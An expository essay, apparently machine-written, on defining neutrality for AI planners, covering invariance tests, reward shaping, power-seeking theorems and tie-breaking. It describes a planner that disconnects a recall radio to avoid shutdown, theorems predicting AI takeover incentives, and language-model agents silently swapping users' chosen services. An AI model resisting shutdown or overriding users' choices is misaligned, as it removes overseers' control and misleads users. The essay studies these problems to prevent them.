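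This would do no harm if planners were exactly optimal. Once the two seconds have broken the tie, an exact maximiser can choose only one plan, so even the X-favouring maximiser buys from Y whenever Y is quicker. But the near-maximiser gives up as much as 0.05 to buy from X, and the wide gate exempts it from the invariance test. It still fails exact optimality, but this no longer distinguishes it from other practical planners, almost all of which also fail on large problems.

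### Payoff-relevant states

Game theorists have met the same difficulty. In many multi-round games, they study strategies that depend only on the parts of the past that still matter for the players' payoffs, and for a long time they decided case by case which parts those were. Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, gave a general definition. They put two histories in the same group if a player has the same preferences over ways of continuing after either one, provided that the other players also ignore differences within the groups. The coarsest such grouping defines the payoff-relevant states, and a strategy is Markov if it prescribes the same behaviour after every history in a group.

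For a broad class of games, the definition is met exactly when the player's payoffs after one history are a positive multiple of the payoffs after the other, plus a term that the player's actions do not affect. This condition is slightly weaker than the strong sense of irrelevance, since a change that doubled the utility of every plan would also count as irrelevant.

Maskin and Tirole also raise the wide-gate problem against their own definition. A slight change to the payoffs can make any two histories differ in a payoff-relevant way, and the restriction to Markov strategies then excludes nothing. They reply with the principle that "minor causes should have minor effects". In the altered game, they keep only the equilibria close to the Markov equilibria of the original. They prove that such equilibria exist for generic games, roughly those without coincidental equalities among the payoffs.

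For a planner, the same principle would require that small changes in the plans' utilities cause only small changes in the choice probabilities. The near-maximiser violates this principle. If X is better than Y by 0.001, a swap makes it switch from plan 1 to plan 2. Every exact maximiser violates the principle too. If the north plans score 1 and 0.999 and the swap exchanges those scores, exact optimality requires the probability of plan 1 to fall from 1 to 0. The result for generic games does not help, because a tie between two plans is a coincidental equality. A planner can obey the principle only by giving nearly equal chances to nearly equal plans, which means that it sometimes takes the worse one.

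### Merging situations that do not differ

AI planning researchers arrived at similar groupings because a planner can handle a much larger problem if it treats many situations as one. They usually work with Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves from state to state by taking actions and collects rewards on the way. One standard way to group the states is bisimulation. Castro, in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits the version for these models to Givan, Dean and Greig's 2003 work. Two states are bisimilar if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of bisimilar states. Because the definition also covers the states that follow, a feature that makes no difference until three steps later still counts as relevant.

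*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) had already described an algorithm that merges equivalent states and returns a smaller problem whose solution also solves the original. A planner given only the smaller problem has a kind of invariance by construction. Under "time", the states "has the part from X" and "has the part from Y" merge, so plans 1 and 2 lead to the same state and differ only in their numbers.

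*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives a single framework for definitions of when two states can be merged, with bisimulation at the strict end. The loosest definitions merge two states whenever the same action is best in both. Looser merging makes the invariance condition stricter, because the planner must ignore more differences. Under the loosest definitions, a planner's choice may depend only on which plans are best, so the minimiser fails. It picks plan 3 or plan 4 when the four plans have utilities of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, but plan 2 or plan 4 when the utilities are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, although plan 1 is best both times. The uneven planner also fails, because it starts choosing at random if plan 4's utility under "time" rises from 0 to 0.5, even though plans 1 and 2 remain the best. The fixed and random planners still pass.

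The wide gate is a problem for exact merging too. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* that exact merging finds nothing to merge where no two situations are exactly alike, and they study merging similar situations instead. Merging similar situations would hide the supplier from the near-maximiser even if X and Y differed by two seconds, but it would also hide the two seconds from planners that could have made honest use of them. Similarity alone also doesn't determine the groups. With a tolerance of 0.05, an outcome worth 0.96 is similar to outcomes worth 1 and 0.92, but those two are not similar to each other. Somebody has to decide where to divide the groups, and can do so in X's favour.

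### The lowest-number maximiser

A planner that always takes the lowest-numbered of the best plans returns plan 1 under "time" both before and after the supplier swap, so it passes the test. It is also exactly optimal. But plan 1 in the original list uses X, because whoever wrote the list put X first on each road. Across the six objectives, this planner buys from X under four and takes the north road under five, whereas the uniform maximiser does each of these half the time on average.

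If the firm always lists its suppliers alphabetically, all the recorded purchases for "north" and "south" will be from X, just as they would be with the X-favouring maximiser. The swap test correctly detects no influence from the supplier, because the choice depended on position in the list, which was correlated with the supplier. A stricter test would also shuffle the numbering, but requiring planners to ignore plan names is already a case of symmetry across objectives.

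The same problem arises whenever two features are correlated. Suppose a planner ignores suppliers' names but breaks ties in favour of the firm with the longer trading record, and X has been in business for longer. The planner passes a test that swaps only the suppliers' names, but fails one that swaps everything about them, because that also swaps their trading records. Whether the planner is invariant to the supplier therefore depends on how much the tester counts as part of "the supplier".

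### Rewriting the objective

A neutral planner should also ignore changes to how an objective is written that don't affect how it ranks plans. The simplest such change is multiplying every utility by the same positive number. True maximisers ignore it, but the near-maximiser does not, because its allowance of 0.05 stays fixed when the utilities are scaled.

A planner that chooses each plan with probability proportional to exp(utility) also fails. Between a plan worth 1 and a plan worth 0, it picks the better one with probability

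e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.718 / 3.718 ≈ 0.73.

If the customer writes the same objective with utilities of 2 and 0, the probability rises to e² / (e² + 1), about 0.88. Multiplying the original utilities by ten would give 0.99995, and dividing them by ten would give 0.52. This planner is not biased towards any supplier, but it serves customers better when they write larger numbers. Its advantage over exact maximisers is that a change of 0.001 in the utilities barely affects its choices.

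Rescaling every objective to run from 0 to 1 before planning would remove the dependence on units, but it has the same drawback as a percentage tolerance. If the possible plans include driving into the river, the planner is almost as likely to pick a plan that was worth 0 before rescaling as one that was worth 1.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewritings of an objective various planners ignore. Its aim was to learn how much a person's behaviour reveals about the person's goals, and behaviour cannot reveal a rewriting that leaves it unchanged. Each planner sorts the possible objectives into classes and treats all the objectives in a class identically. In the four-plan example, the uniform maximiser has 15 classes, one for each set of plans that could be jointly best. The fixed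 and random planners put every objective in a single class, so they pass every test of this kind. Requiring exact optimality limits which objectives can share a class, because a planner that gives "north" and "south" the same answer must fail at least one of them.

Rescaling is not the only rewriting that preserves the best plans. When a plan unfolds in steps and earns rewards along the way, engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learning system towards the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this safely. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, with 0 for the final state, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a with

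R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which says how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Over a whole journey, each potential that the system gains on entering a state it loses again on leaving. What remains is an amount that depends only on the starting state and is therefore the same for every plan.

Suppose the lorry starts in the yard, which has potential 0, and that there is no discounting. The north road has potential 0.2 and the south road 0.6.

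| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| yard to north road | 0 | 0.2 |
| north road to delivery | 1 | 0.8 |
| yard to south road | 0 | 0.6 |
| south road to delivery | 0 | −0.6 |

The totals are still 1 for the north and 0 for the south, so a planner that adds up whole journeys takes the north road under either version. A planner that looks only one step ahead had no reason to prefer either road before, but now goes south. Shaping therefore exposes a weakness that a rescaling test would not detect. The same short-sightedness made Shah and colleagues' myopic planner appear to favor nearby rewards.

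Extra rewards that do not come from a potential can change the task. If there were a bonus for every mile driven towards the supplier and no matching deduction for miles driven away, the total bonus would be highest for a lorry that drove back and forth all day. Ng and colleagues traced several known faults in reward shaping to bonuses that were not based on potentials.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the exp(utility) planner, in the version that adds up future rewards, ignores potential-based shaping but not rescaling. It also ignores changes that move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. These changes are safe only as long as the probabilities stay the same. If a plan leads to dry or wet weather with equal chances, an objective that gives 1 in both cases has the same expected utility as one that gives 2 for dry and 0 for wet. If dry weather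 becomes certain, the first objective still gives the plan 1 but the second gives it 2, so treating them alike would be wrong. Potential-based shaping, in contrast, leaves the best plans unchanged whatever the probabilities are.

### Neutrality about shutdown

Some researchers would deliberately make an agent invariant to a feature that matters to its objective. The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on the shutdown problem, the concern that capable AI agents will resist shutdown because an agent that is off can achieve nothing further. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown. An agent that satisfies POST can prefer one three-day trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a three-day trajectory and a one-day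 one.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If an agent were indifferent between a one-day trajectory and a three-day trajectory worth 3, it would prefer a three-day trajectory worth 3.1 to the one-day trajectory, and POST rules that out.

Thornley derives a principle called Neutrality+ from POST and some further conditions. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the different trajectory lengths. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* includes a simpler condition, Neutrality, under which the agent never gives anything up to shift probability from one trajectory length to another.

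Suppose the firm might recall its lorry by radio after one errand, and otherwise lets it complete three. Each errand is worth 1, and the chance of an early recall is 0.5. The planner could have the radio disconnected, which would lower the day's value by 0.05 but cut the chance of recall to 0.1. For an ordinary maximiser, leaving the radio alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and disconnecting it has an expected value of 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 2.95 = 2.75, so it disconnects the radio. A neutral agent only compares days with the same number of errands. Disconnecting the radio loses 0.05 whether the lorry completes one errand or three, so the agent leaves it alone.

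In the strong sense defined above, recall is relevant to the firm's objective because it changes how much work the lorry does. An agent that ignores recall gives up 0.75 of expected utility, so it is not optimal by that objective. Thornley's neutrality is therefore a value that designers add to keep control, much as photocopier makers added a refusal to copy banknotes.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train the property into small agents. The agents move around simple grids, where they can press a button that delays shutdown and so lengthens the game. The training reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of game. The researchers score Neutrality by how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths, and the trained agents came close to the best possible score. An agent that tossed a coin to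 choose the length and then wandered about would score equally well, for the same reason that the random planner passes the supplier swap. So the researchers also score Usefulness, which is how well the agent does given the length of the game, and the trained agents came close to the maximum on that as well.

Requiring an even spread is stricter than requiring that the agent give up nothing to shift probability. An agent that always chose the short game when it lost nothing by doing so would meet the second requirement, but it would get the lowest score for Neutrality.

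### Language-model agents and features that the task leaves open

Language models now choose services, products and software tools for people who rarely say which supplier they prefer. Several research groups have tested these models with something close to the supplier swap.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, gave seven language models 17,014 programming requests covering 30 kinds of application. For requests to write new code, they counted how often each provider's services appeared and summarised the counts with the Gini index, which is 0 when all providers appear equally often and approaches 1 when only one provider appears. The median Gini index was 0.80. For speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers.

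These counts alone do not show a bias, because the services may differ in quality or price. If they do, the provider is irrelevant to the task only in the weak sense. Zhang and colleagues roughly compared the counts with market shares. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft's Azure had 23%, but Amazon's services appeared in more than 30% of the models' cloud-hosting code and Azure in only 2%. Popularity does not explain that difference, but quality or price still might.

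The other half of the study does not have this weakness. Each request was to debug, translate or extend code that already used a particular service. In 11,582 of 571,057 answers, about 2%, the model replaced the user's service with another provider's without saying so. The researchers then tried different instructions on a smaller set of requests, to which they had added many that triggered replacements. Telling the model to keep the named service lowered the replacement rate by about 20 percentage points on average. Telling it to answer fairly and objectively raised the rate in all seven models. Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are dated.

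Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had more control over the alternatives. They built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four, and asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something that would suit a typical person. For each of eight product types, they generated 500 pages, randomly varying positions, prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags. They then fitted a model in which the chance of buying a product is proportional to exp(score), where the score has separate terms for position, price and the other features.

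All three agents favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner, where it sold 4.5% of the time, to the middle of the top row made it about five times as likely to sell. Position still affected the agents' choices when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page, and telling them to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

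The fitted model also measures this influence in terms of price. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score, and each unit of the logarithm of price subtracts 1.623. A seller who moves to the top row can therefore multiply the price by exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1, before losing the advantage. Position overrides the buyer's interest in a low price, as supplier X does for the near-maximiser, but with a much larger allowance. Simpler trials gave a similar result. When one product had a rating 0.1 higher than otherwise identical alternatives, Claude Sonnet 4 bought one of the others in 28.7% of trials.

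A preference for an option's position can also look like loyalty to a provider. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers? (2026)* tested coding agents whose developers also sell, or are affiliated with, one of the services on offer. The agents chose the affiliated services 67.3% of the time when those were listed first in the prompt, 30.2% when they were listed last, and 34.9% when the order was randomised. An experimenter who always listed the affiliated option first would have reported nearly twice as much favouritism as one who randomised the order. This is the same effect as with the lowest-number maximiser, but in a real system.

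*BiasBusters (2025)* found a related pattern among six models choosing between interchangeable web services. Order usually had little effect on models that strongly preferred a particular service, and more effect on models that didn't. *Source Preference in the Wild (2026)* comes closest to the supplier swap. It exchanges the source names shown to a web-searching agent while keeping the content the same, so any change in the agent's choice must come from the displayed name.

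The most recent of these experiments distinguishes between breaking a tie and overriding the task. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, gave five models sets of two, three or five tools that did the same job and differed in one part of their listing. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with extended reasoning off or set to the minimum. The researchers rotated the order so that every tool appeared equally often in each position. When only the names differed, the models often took the first tool listed, and in some comparisons position alone determined Qwen3.7-Plus's choices.

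The labels on a tool's input fields had a larger effect. When models chose between two email tools, labelling the recipient field "recipient_id" instead of "to" reduced a tool's share of the choices to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Labelling it "receiver" left the share at 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" sounds as though it needs an account number rather than an email address. If so, the models were using the label as evidence about whether the tool would work, and the label was irrelevant only in the weak sense.

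The researchers also asked for a copy of the email to go to a second person, which only one of the tools could do. All five models chose that tool, even when it came second. So the models chose by position only when both tools could do the task, which is how the lowest-number maximiser behaves.

Task requirements did not override advertising language as reliably. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked two OpenAI models to choose between pairs of tool listings that differed only in praise, in a checkable specification or in order. Praise made the models more likely to choose a tool, sometimes even one whose capacity was too small for the job. Wang suggests that the registries where agents find tools should list capacities in separate fields, hide sales text from agents and randomise the order. Randomising the order needs no change to the planner. If the registry shuffles the list before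 each request, an agent that always takes the first of several tied tools gives each the same chance.

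## Treating every objective alike

The uneven planner achieves "north" perfectly but achieves "plans 1 and 4" only by chance. It still passed the supplier swap, because that test changes the world and keeps the objective the same. To test whether a planner treats some objectives better than others, we have to change the objective and keep the world fixed.

Suppose we exchange the utilities of two plans. If the planner treats all objectives alike, the two plans should also exchange their chances of selection. Symmetry across objectives requires this for every way of reshuffling the utilities. Let u be the list of the four plans' utilities, and let f(u) be the list of probabilities with which the planner picks them. A permutation φ moves the entries of a list to new positions. A planner is symmetric if, for every u and every φ,

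f(φ·u) = φ·f(u).

Reshuffling the utilities before the planner chooses must therefore give the same result as reshuffling the probabilities afterwards.

### Exchanging two plans

Let φ exchange plans 2 and 4. It turns the utilities of "north", (1, 1, 0, 0), into (1, 0, 0, 1), which are the utilities of "plans 1 and 4". The uniform maximiser's probabilities under "north" are (½, ½, 0, 0). Exchanging the entries for plans 2 and 4 gives (½, 0, 0, ½), which are its probabilities under "plans 1 and 4". The uneven planner has the same probabilities under "north", so it should also have (½, 0, 0, ½) under "plans 1 and 4". It fails because it gives every plan a probability of ¼ instead.

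The two planners that favour X pass this exchange because plans 2 and 4 both buy from Y. The fixed planner also passes, because the exchange doesn't move plan 1. All three fail when plans 1 and 2 are exchanged. Both plans have utility 1 under "north", so this exchange doesn't change the objective, and each planner returns the same probabilities as before. These match the exchanged probabilities only if plans 1 and 2 are equally likely, but all three planners pick plan 1 every time.

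| Planner | Chances of plans 1 to 4 under "north" | Exchange 2 and 4 | Exchange 1 and 2 | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform maximiser | ½, ½, 0, 0 | passes | passes | yes |
| X-favouring maximiser | 1, 0, 0, 0 | passes | fails | no |
| Near-maximiser | 1, 0, 0, 0 | passes | fails | no |
| Fixed planner | 1, 0, 0, 0 | passes | fails | no |
| Random planner | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | passes | passes | yes |
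| Minimiser | 0, 0, ½, ½ | passes | passes | yes |
| Uneven planner | ½, ½, 0, 0 | fails | passes | no |

The two middle columns start from "north". The last column covers every objective and all 24 ways of reordering four plans.

### Why the minimiser passes

The 24 permutations include ones that turn "north" into each of the other five objectives, so a symmetric planner's behaviour under "north" determines its behaviour under all six. Under "north", plans 1 and 2 must have equal chances of being picked, and so must plans 3 and 4. The planner's behaviour is therefore fully determined by p, the chance that it picks one of the two best plans. The uniform maximiser has p = 1, the random planner has p = ½ and the minimiser has p = 0.

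Symmetry requires p to be the same for all six objectives, but p can have any value. The minimiser therefore satisfies symmetry, because it treats every objective equally badly. A neutral planner must serve its objective and let nothing else influence its choice. Symmetry is a strict version of the demand that nothing else influence the choice, but it does nothing to ensure that the planner serves the objective.

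When utilities can take any values, there are many more symmetric planners. A planner is symmetric exactly when each plan's probability depends only on that plan's utility and on the other utilities, regardless of which plans have them. Turner and Tadepalli prove that planners that choose on expected utility alone are symmetric. The converse holds because any two lists that contain the same numbers are permutations of each other. A planner that always takes the second-best plan is therefore symmetric, and so is the exp(utility) planner, even though its choices depend on the units of utility. A quantilizer is symmetric if its base distribution gives every plan the same chance, but not if that distribution copies the dispatchers who bought from X four times out of five.

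The uneven planner is harder to judge. Suppose its programmers had it choose the road and the supplier separately, each time comparing the average utilities of the two options and tossing a coin if they were equal. Under "north", the north road averages 1 and the south road 0, so it goes north and tosses a coin for the supplier. Under "plans 1 and 4", both roads average ½ and so do both suppliers, so it tosses a coin twice and picks a plan at random. This method reproduces the uneven planner's behaviour under all six objectives, although nobody meant to disadvantage firms that care about combinations. Under symmetry, the result still counts as partiality, because only the planner's responses to objectives matter, not the reasons for them.

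### Orbits and retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli needed less than full symmetry because they asked what an agent does under most of the objectives it might have. To define "most", they group each objective with all its permutations and call the group an orbit. The six objectives of the four-plan example form a single orbit. If the four plans had four different utilities, the orbit would contain 24 objectives.

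Given two sets of outcomes, A and B, a planner favours whichever set it is more likely to bring about. In the simplest version of the definition, a planner is retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ, the same for every objective u, such that whenever the planner favours A under u, it favours B under φ·u.

A stronger version uses n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, which may differ from orbit to orbit. They have to meet three conditions:

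- If the planner favours A under some objective in the orbit, each φᵢ turns that objective into one under which it favours B.
- The new objective belongs to the range of objectives under consideration.
- Two different permutations in the list never produce the same new objective, even if they start from different ones.

Suppose the planner favours A under k objectives in an orbit. A permutation never turns two different objectives into the same one, so each of the n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ produces k different objectives under which the planner favours B. The third condition rules out any overlap between these sets. The planner therefore favours B under at least n × k objectives in the orbit, compared with k for A. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), an earlier paper by Turner and four colleagues, compares this kind of count to a vote in which the members of an orbit are the voters.

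Symmetry fixes the probability of every plan after every permutation. Retargetability from a set of plans A to a set B is limited to cases where the planner is more likely to choose from A to begin with, and it only constrains which set is more likely after certain permutations. Every symmetric planner is retargetable from one set of plans to any separate set that is at least as large, but many planners that are far from symmetric are also retargetable. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples has a dial with six settings instead of utilities, and it picks an outcome in A at setting 1 and an outcome in B at the other five.

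A planner can also be retargetable because it is biased. The X-favouring maximiser favours the Y plans under one of the six objectives, "Y" itself, and the X plans under the other five. Five permutations each turn "Y" into a different one of those five, so within this orbit the planner is retargetable from Y to X with n = 5. The uniform maximiser favours X under one objective, Y under one, and neither under the remaining four. To detect the bias, we have to check for retargetability in both directions. The X-favouring maximiser is not retargetable from X to Y, because a permutation cannot turn five objectives into one.

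A planner that never favours A is automatically retargetable from A to B, because the condition applies only to objectives under which the planner favours A. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a video-game character can start with any of five actions, where A contains "down" and B contains the other four. A random chooser picks from B with probability 4/5 whatever the objective, so it is retargetable from A to B. A chooser that always picks "down" is not, but it is retargetable from B to A because it never favours B.

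### Pac-Man and the count of objectives

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theory with Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze while avoiding ghosts. In their simplified version, the game ends when a nearby ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or when he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Utility of death | Utility of cherry | Utility of apple | Maximiser picks | Minimiser picks |
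|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | apple |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | cherry |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | death |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | death |

The maximiser survives under four of the six objectives. Whenever death is best, swapping its utility with the cherry's gives one objective that favours survival, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. The same holds for any three distinct utilities, so two thirds of the objectives in every such orbit favour survival. The minimiser also survives under four of the six, because minimising u is the same as maximising −u. The random planner survives with probability two thirds under every objective.

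Other decision rules have a similar tendency. Turner and Tadepalli's examples include a satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes that reach a threshold. With a threshold of 3, it is certain to survive under two of the six objectives and equally likely to survive or die under the other four. The tendency grows with the number of options. Turner and Tadepalli proved the earlier paper's conjecture that if going right leads to 500 times as many options as going left, going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions.

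A planner can therefore treat every objective alike and still end up in some places far more often than in others.

### Does the tendency count as a preference?

One can argue that it does not. The maximiser in the table picks death whenever death scores highest, and nothing in its procedure refers to survival. In a game with two deaths and one fruit, it would die under two thirds of the objectives. Removing its tendency to survive would also make it a worse planner. To die under three of the six objectives instead of two, it would have to pick death where a fruit scores higher, losing at least 5 points out of 10.

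However, an operator may not know the planner's objective. If most of the objectives it might have favour staying switched on, the operator should expect it to resist being switched off, just as if it had a preference for survival. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, drew a similar conclusion from his theorems, predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

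An interested party can also exploit this tendency by adding options. Suppose supplier X offers nine slightly different delivery options and supplier Y offers one. If the ten plans have distinct utilities, a maximiser buys from X under nine tenths of the permuted objectives, and X gains this advantage without altering the planner.

I find the argument that the planner doesn't add a preference more convincing, because every exactly optimal planner has the same tendency wherever one plan is strictly best. An overseer who counted that tendency as a preference would have to reject all of these planners. But then a neutral planner does not guarantee neutral effects, and the overseer also has to look at who drew up the list of plans.

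### Criticism of the counting arguments

The number of ways to reach an outcome depends partly on how the outcome is described. If the game had ten death animations and each counted as a separate outcome, death would be best under 10 of every 12 permuted objectives, even though the maze and the ghosts would be the same.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases an objection on this. In an example from Turner and colleagues' earlier paper, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down. Shutdown is a single, permanent state, so most permuted reward functions favour a room. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep and from which it cannot return. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most permuted reward functions favour going there. If this result showed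 how agents would behave, adding a Dreamland would be an easy way to keep AI agents out of trouble. The reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike abandons the assumption that states are interchangeable, which the original argument about shutdown relied on.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on the objective it has, so facts about permutations of that objective are weak evidence of what it will do. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, at −100. If blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 are added, 18 of the 24 permutations favour a crime. The added options do not make him any more likely to have become a criminal, because he did not acquire his values at random. He also points out that "power" in these theorems means being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they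 are, so an agent that wanted to save whales would seek it too.

The theorems also have technical limits. In Thorstad's presentation, the result about which of two actions tends to be best applies only if no third action leads to the same places. If the lorry could also wait in the yard for a minute and then choose a road, the result would not apply to the choice between north and south.

Turner himself has since become one of the harshest critics. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) calls both papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He blames the idea, which he now thinks is mistaken, that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek to maximise their reward. He also quotes a draft by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope on why counting is a poor guide to what training produces. Nearly all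 functions that fit a set of worked sums get new sums wrong, yet networks trained on four-digit addition learn to add.

These objections are to the inference from "most permutations of an objective" to "most objectives that real systems will have", not to the proofs. I think the critics are right about that inference, because the theorems do not cover how a system gets its objective. Defining neutrality as symmetry does not require the inference, because the definition only compares how a planner responds to different objectives.

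### Which permutations to demand

A symmetry-based definition of neutrality must specify which permutations of utilities it covers, and requiring all of them is a strong demand. Suppose one available plan is to leave the lorry in the yard, and another is the shortest possible tour of 25 stops. Any planner can serve an objective that gives 1 to staying in the yard and 0 to everything else. If the two plans' utilities are swapped, a symmetric planner has to find the shortest tour just as reliably, even though there are far too many possible orders to compare.

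Turner and Tadepalli describe the same gap in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids traps. Any reasonable learning algorithm learns to stay put if the only reward is for being in the starting state, but most algorithms available in 2022 would never find that reward if it were moved to the end of the game. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could retarget it to another room. An algorithm that could explore three more rooms would be retargetable. If it stayed in the first room for a key, swapping the values of keys and swords would make it leave to get a sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable. A failure of symmetry may therefore show only that a planner is weak.

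Some permutations of the plans' utilities describe objectives that cannot exist. Suppose the firm adds a fifth plan, which is to toss a coin and then carry out plan 1 or plan 2. Its expected utility is always the average of theirs, so no objective makes it better than both, and a permutation cannot give it the single highest utility. Turner and Tadepalli's results avoid this problem by permuting the utilities of outcomes, and only in ways that leave the set of available gambles unchanged. Swapping the outcomes of plans 1 and 2 is allowed because the coin toss stays the same, but swapping those of plans 1 and 3 would turn it into a coin toss between plans 3 and 2, which the firm does not have.

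The result also depends on whether the permutations rearrange the utilities of first actions or of final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first actions and dies after any of them except "down". If the utilities are assigned to these actions and are all different, "down" is best under only a fifth of the permutations, so a maximiser usually dies. If they are assigned to what the screen shows a thousand steps later, far more of the possible outcomes require survival, so a maximiser usually lives.

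A weaker requirement covers only permutations that are symmetries of the environment, which swap plans that differ only in name. In the four-plan example, the result depends on how alike the roads and suppliers are.

| What is interchangeable | Number of permutations | Planners that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any two plans | 24 | X-favouring maximiser, near-maximiser, fixed planner, uneven planner |
| The two roads, and the two suppliers | 4 | X-favouring maximiser, near-maximiser, fixed planner |
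| The two suppliers only | 2 | X-favouring maximiser, near-maximiser, fixed planner |
| Nothing | 1 | none |

The condition no longer rules out the uneven planner once we drop every permutation that can turn an objective about the road alone, or the supplier alone, into one about combinations. The north road is quicker, so the two roads are not really alike, which leaves only the exchange of suppliers. If X's depot has a slightly wider gate, we have to drop that exchange too. Only the identity permutation then remains, and the condition becomes f(u) = f(u), which every planner satisfies. Invariance became trivial in the same way once every feature had some small effect.

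Turner and Tadepalli take an intermediate approach to Montezuma's Revenge. They consider objectives that add up fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds, and permute only those four values. Each of the 24 permutations produces an objective that a designer might plausibly write. But the choice of features determines what the test can detect. If every objective for the lorry consists of one value for going north and another for buying from X, swapping those values never produces "plans 1 and 4", so the uneven planner passes the test.

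Another compromise is to require symmetry only among plans that are equally hard to find. A planner that missed the 25-stop tour could then still pass, but the X-favouring maximiser would fail, since its four plans are all easy to find. But difficulty depends on the planner. If a planner's maps leave out the streets around Y's depot, every plan that uses Y is hard for it to find, so it could pass despite the kind of bias the test is meant to detect. Difficulty would have to be measured independently of the planner, for example by the time a standard search program takes to find each plan, and that program would need good maps of Y's streets.

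## Choosing between equally good plans

Some permutations require too much of a planner, but exchanging two tied plans doesn't require it to find anything new. Under "north", exchanging plans 1 and 2 was enough to reveal the X-favouring maximiser's bias. The same exchange also gives a proof of two general results about ties.

### Why a deterministic planner cannot be symmetric

Under "north", exchanging plans 1 and 2 leaves the objective unchanged, so a symmetric planner must give them equal probability. The same is true of plans 3 and 4. A deterministic planner gives one plan a probability of 1 and the others 0, so it violates one of these two equalities whichever plan it picks. Therefore no deterministic planner is symmetric, however well or badly it serves the objective.

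The proof relies on an objective under which every plan ties with another. If the utilities were 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, a deterministic planner could avoid the problem by choosing plan 3, which ties with nothing, but it would get 0.5 less utility than the maximum. A deterministic planner that is exactly optimal can't do this, so any tie for best is enough to make it fail. The lowest-number maximiser, for example, fails whenever two plans tie for best.

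Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a similar result for rankings, with applications from chess tournaments to elections. If some relabelling of the contestants leaves all the data unchanged but puts one contestant in another's place, no deterministic rule can treat all the contestants alike and rank them without ties. For example, suppose football team a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, all by the same margin, and the three teams have identical results against everyone else. Replacing a with b, b with c and c with a leaves the record unchanged. A rule that treats the teams alike and ranks a above b would therefore also have to rank b above c and c above a, which is impossible.

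Feys lists four compromises a rule can make. It can leave ties standing, favour particular contestants, randomise, or bring in outside data. After John Isner and Nicolas Mahut played a final set to 70–68 at Wimbledon in 2010, the tournament later introduced a short playoff at 12–12. Feys argues that the playoff only moves the arbitrariness, because it is a separate contest and the earlier play does not determine who wins it.

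For a planner, outside data means anything besides the objective. A planner can use outside data, such as suppliers' trading records, to break ties. Its choices can then be deterministic and each can have a reason, but the reason for choosing one tied plan over another does not come from the objective.

### Neutrality in voting theory

Voting theorists call a rule neutral if it treats all candidates alike, and anonymous if it treats all voters alike. *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (May, 1952) considers rules for two candidates in which either can win or they can tie. Majority rule is the only such rule that is neutral and anonymous, always gives a result, and responds positively to votes, so that one voter moving towards a candidate turns a tie into a win for that candidate.

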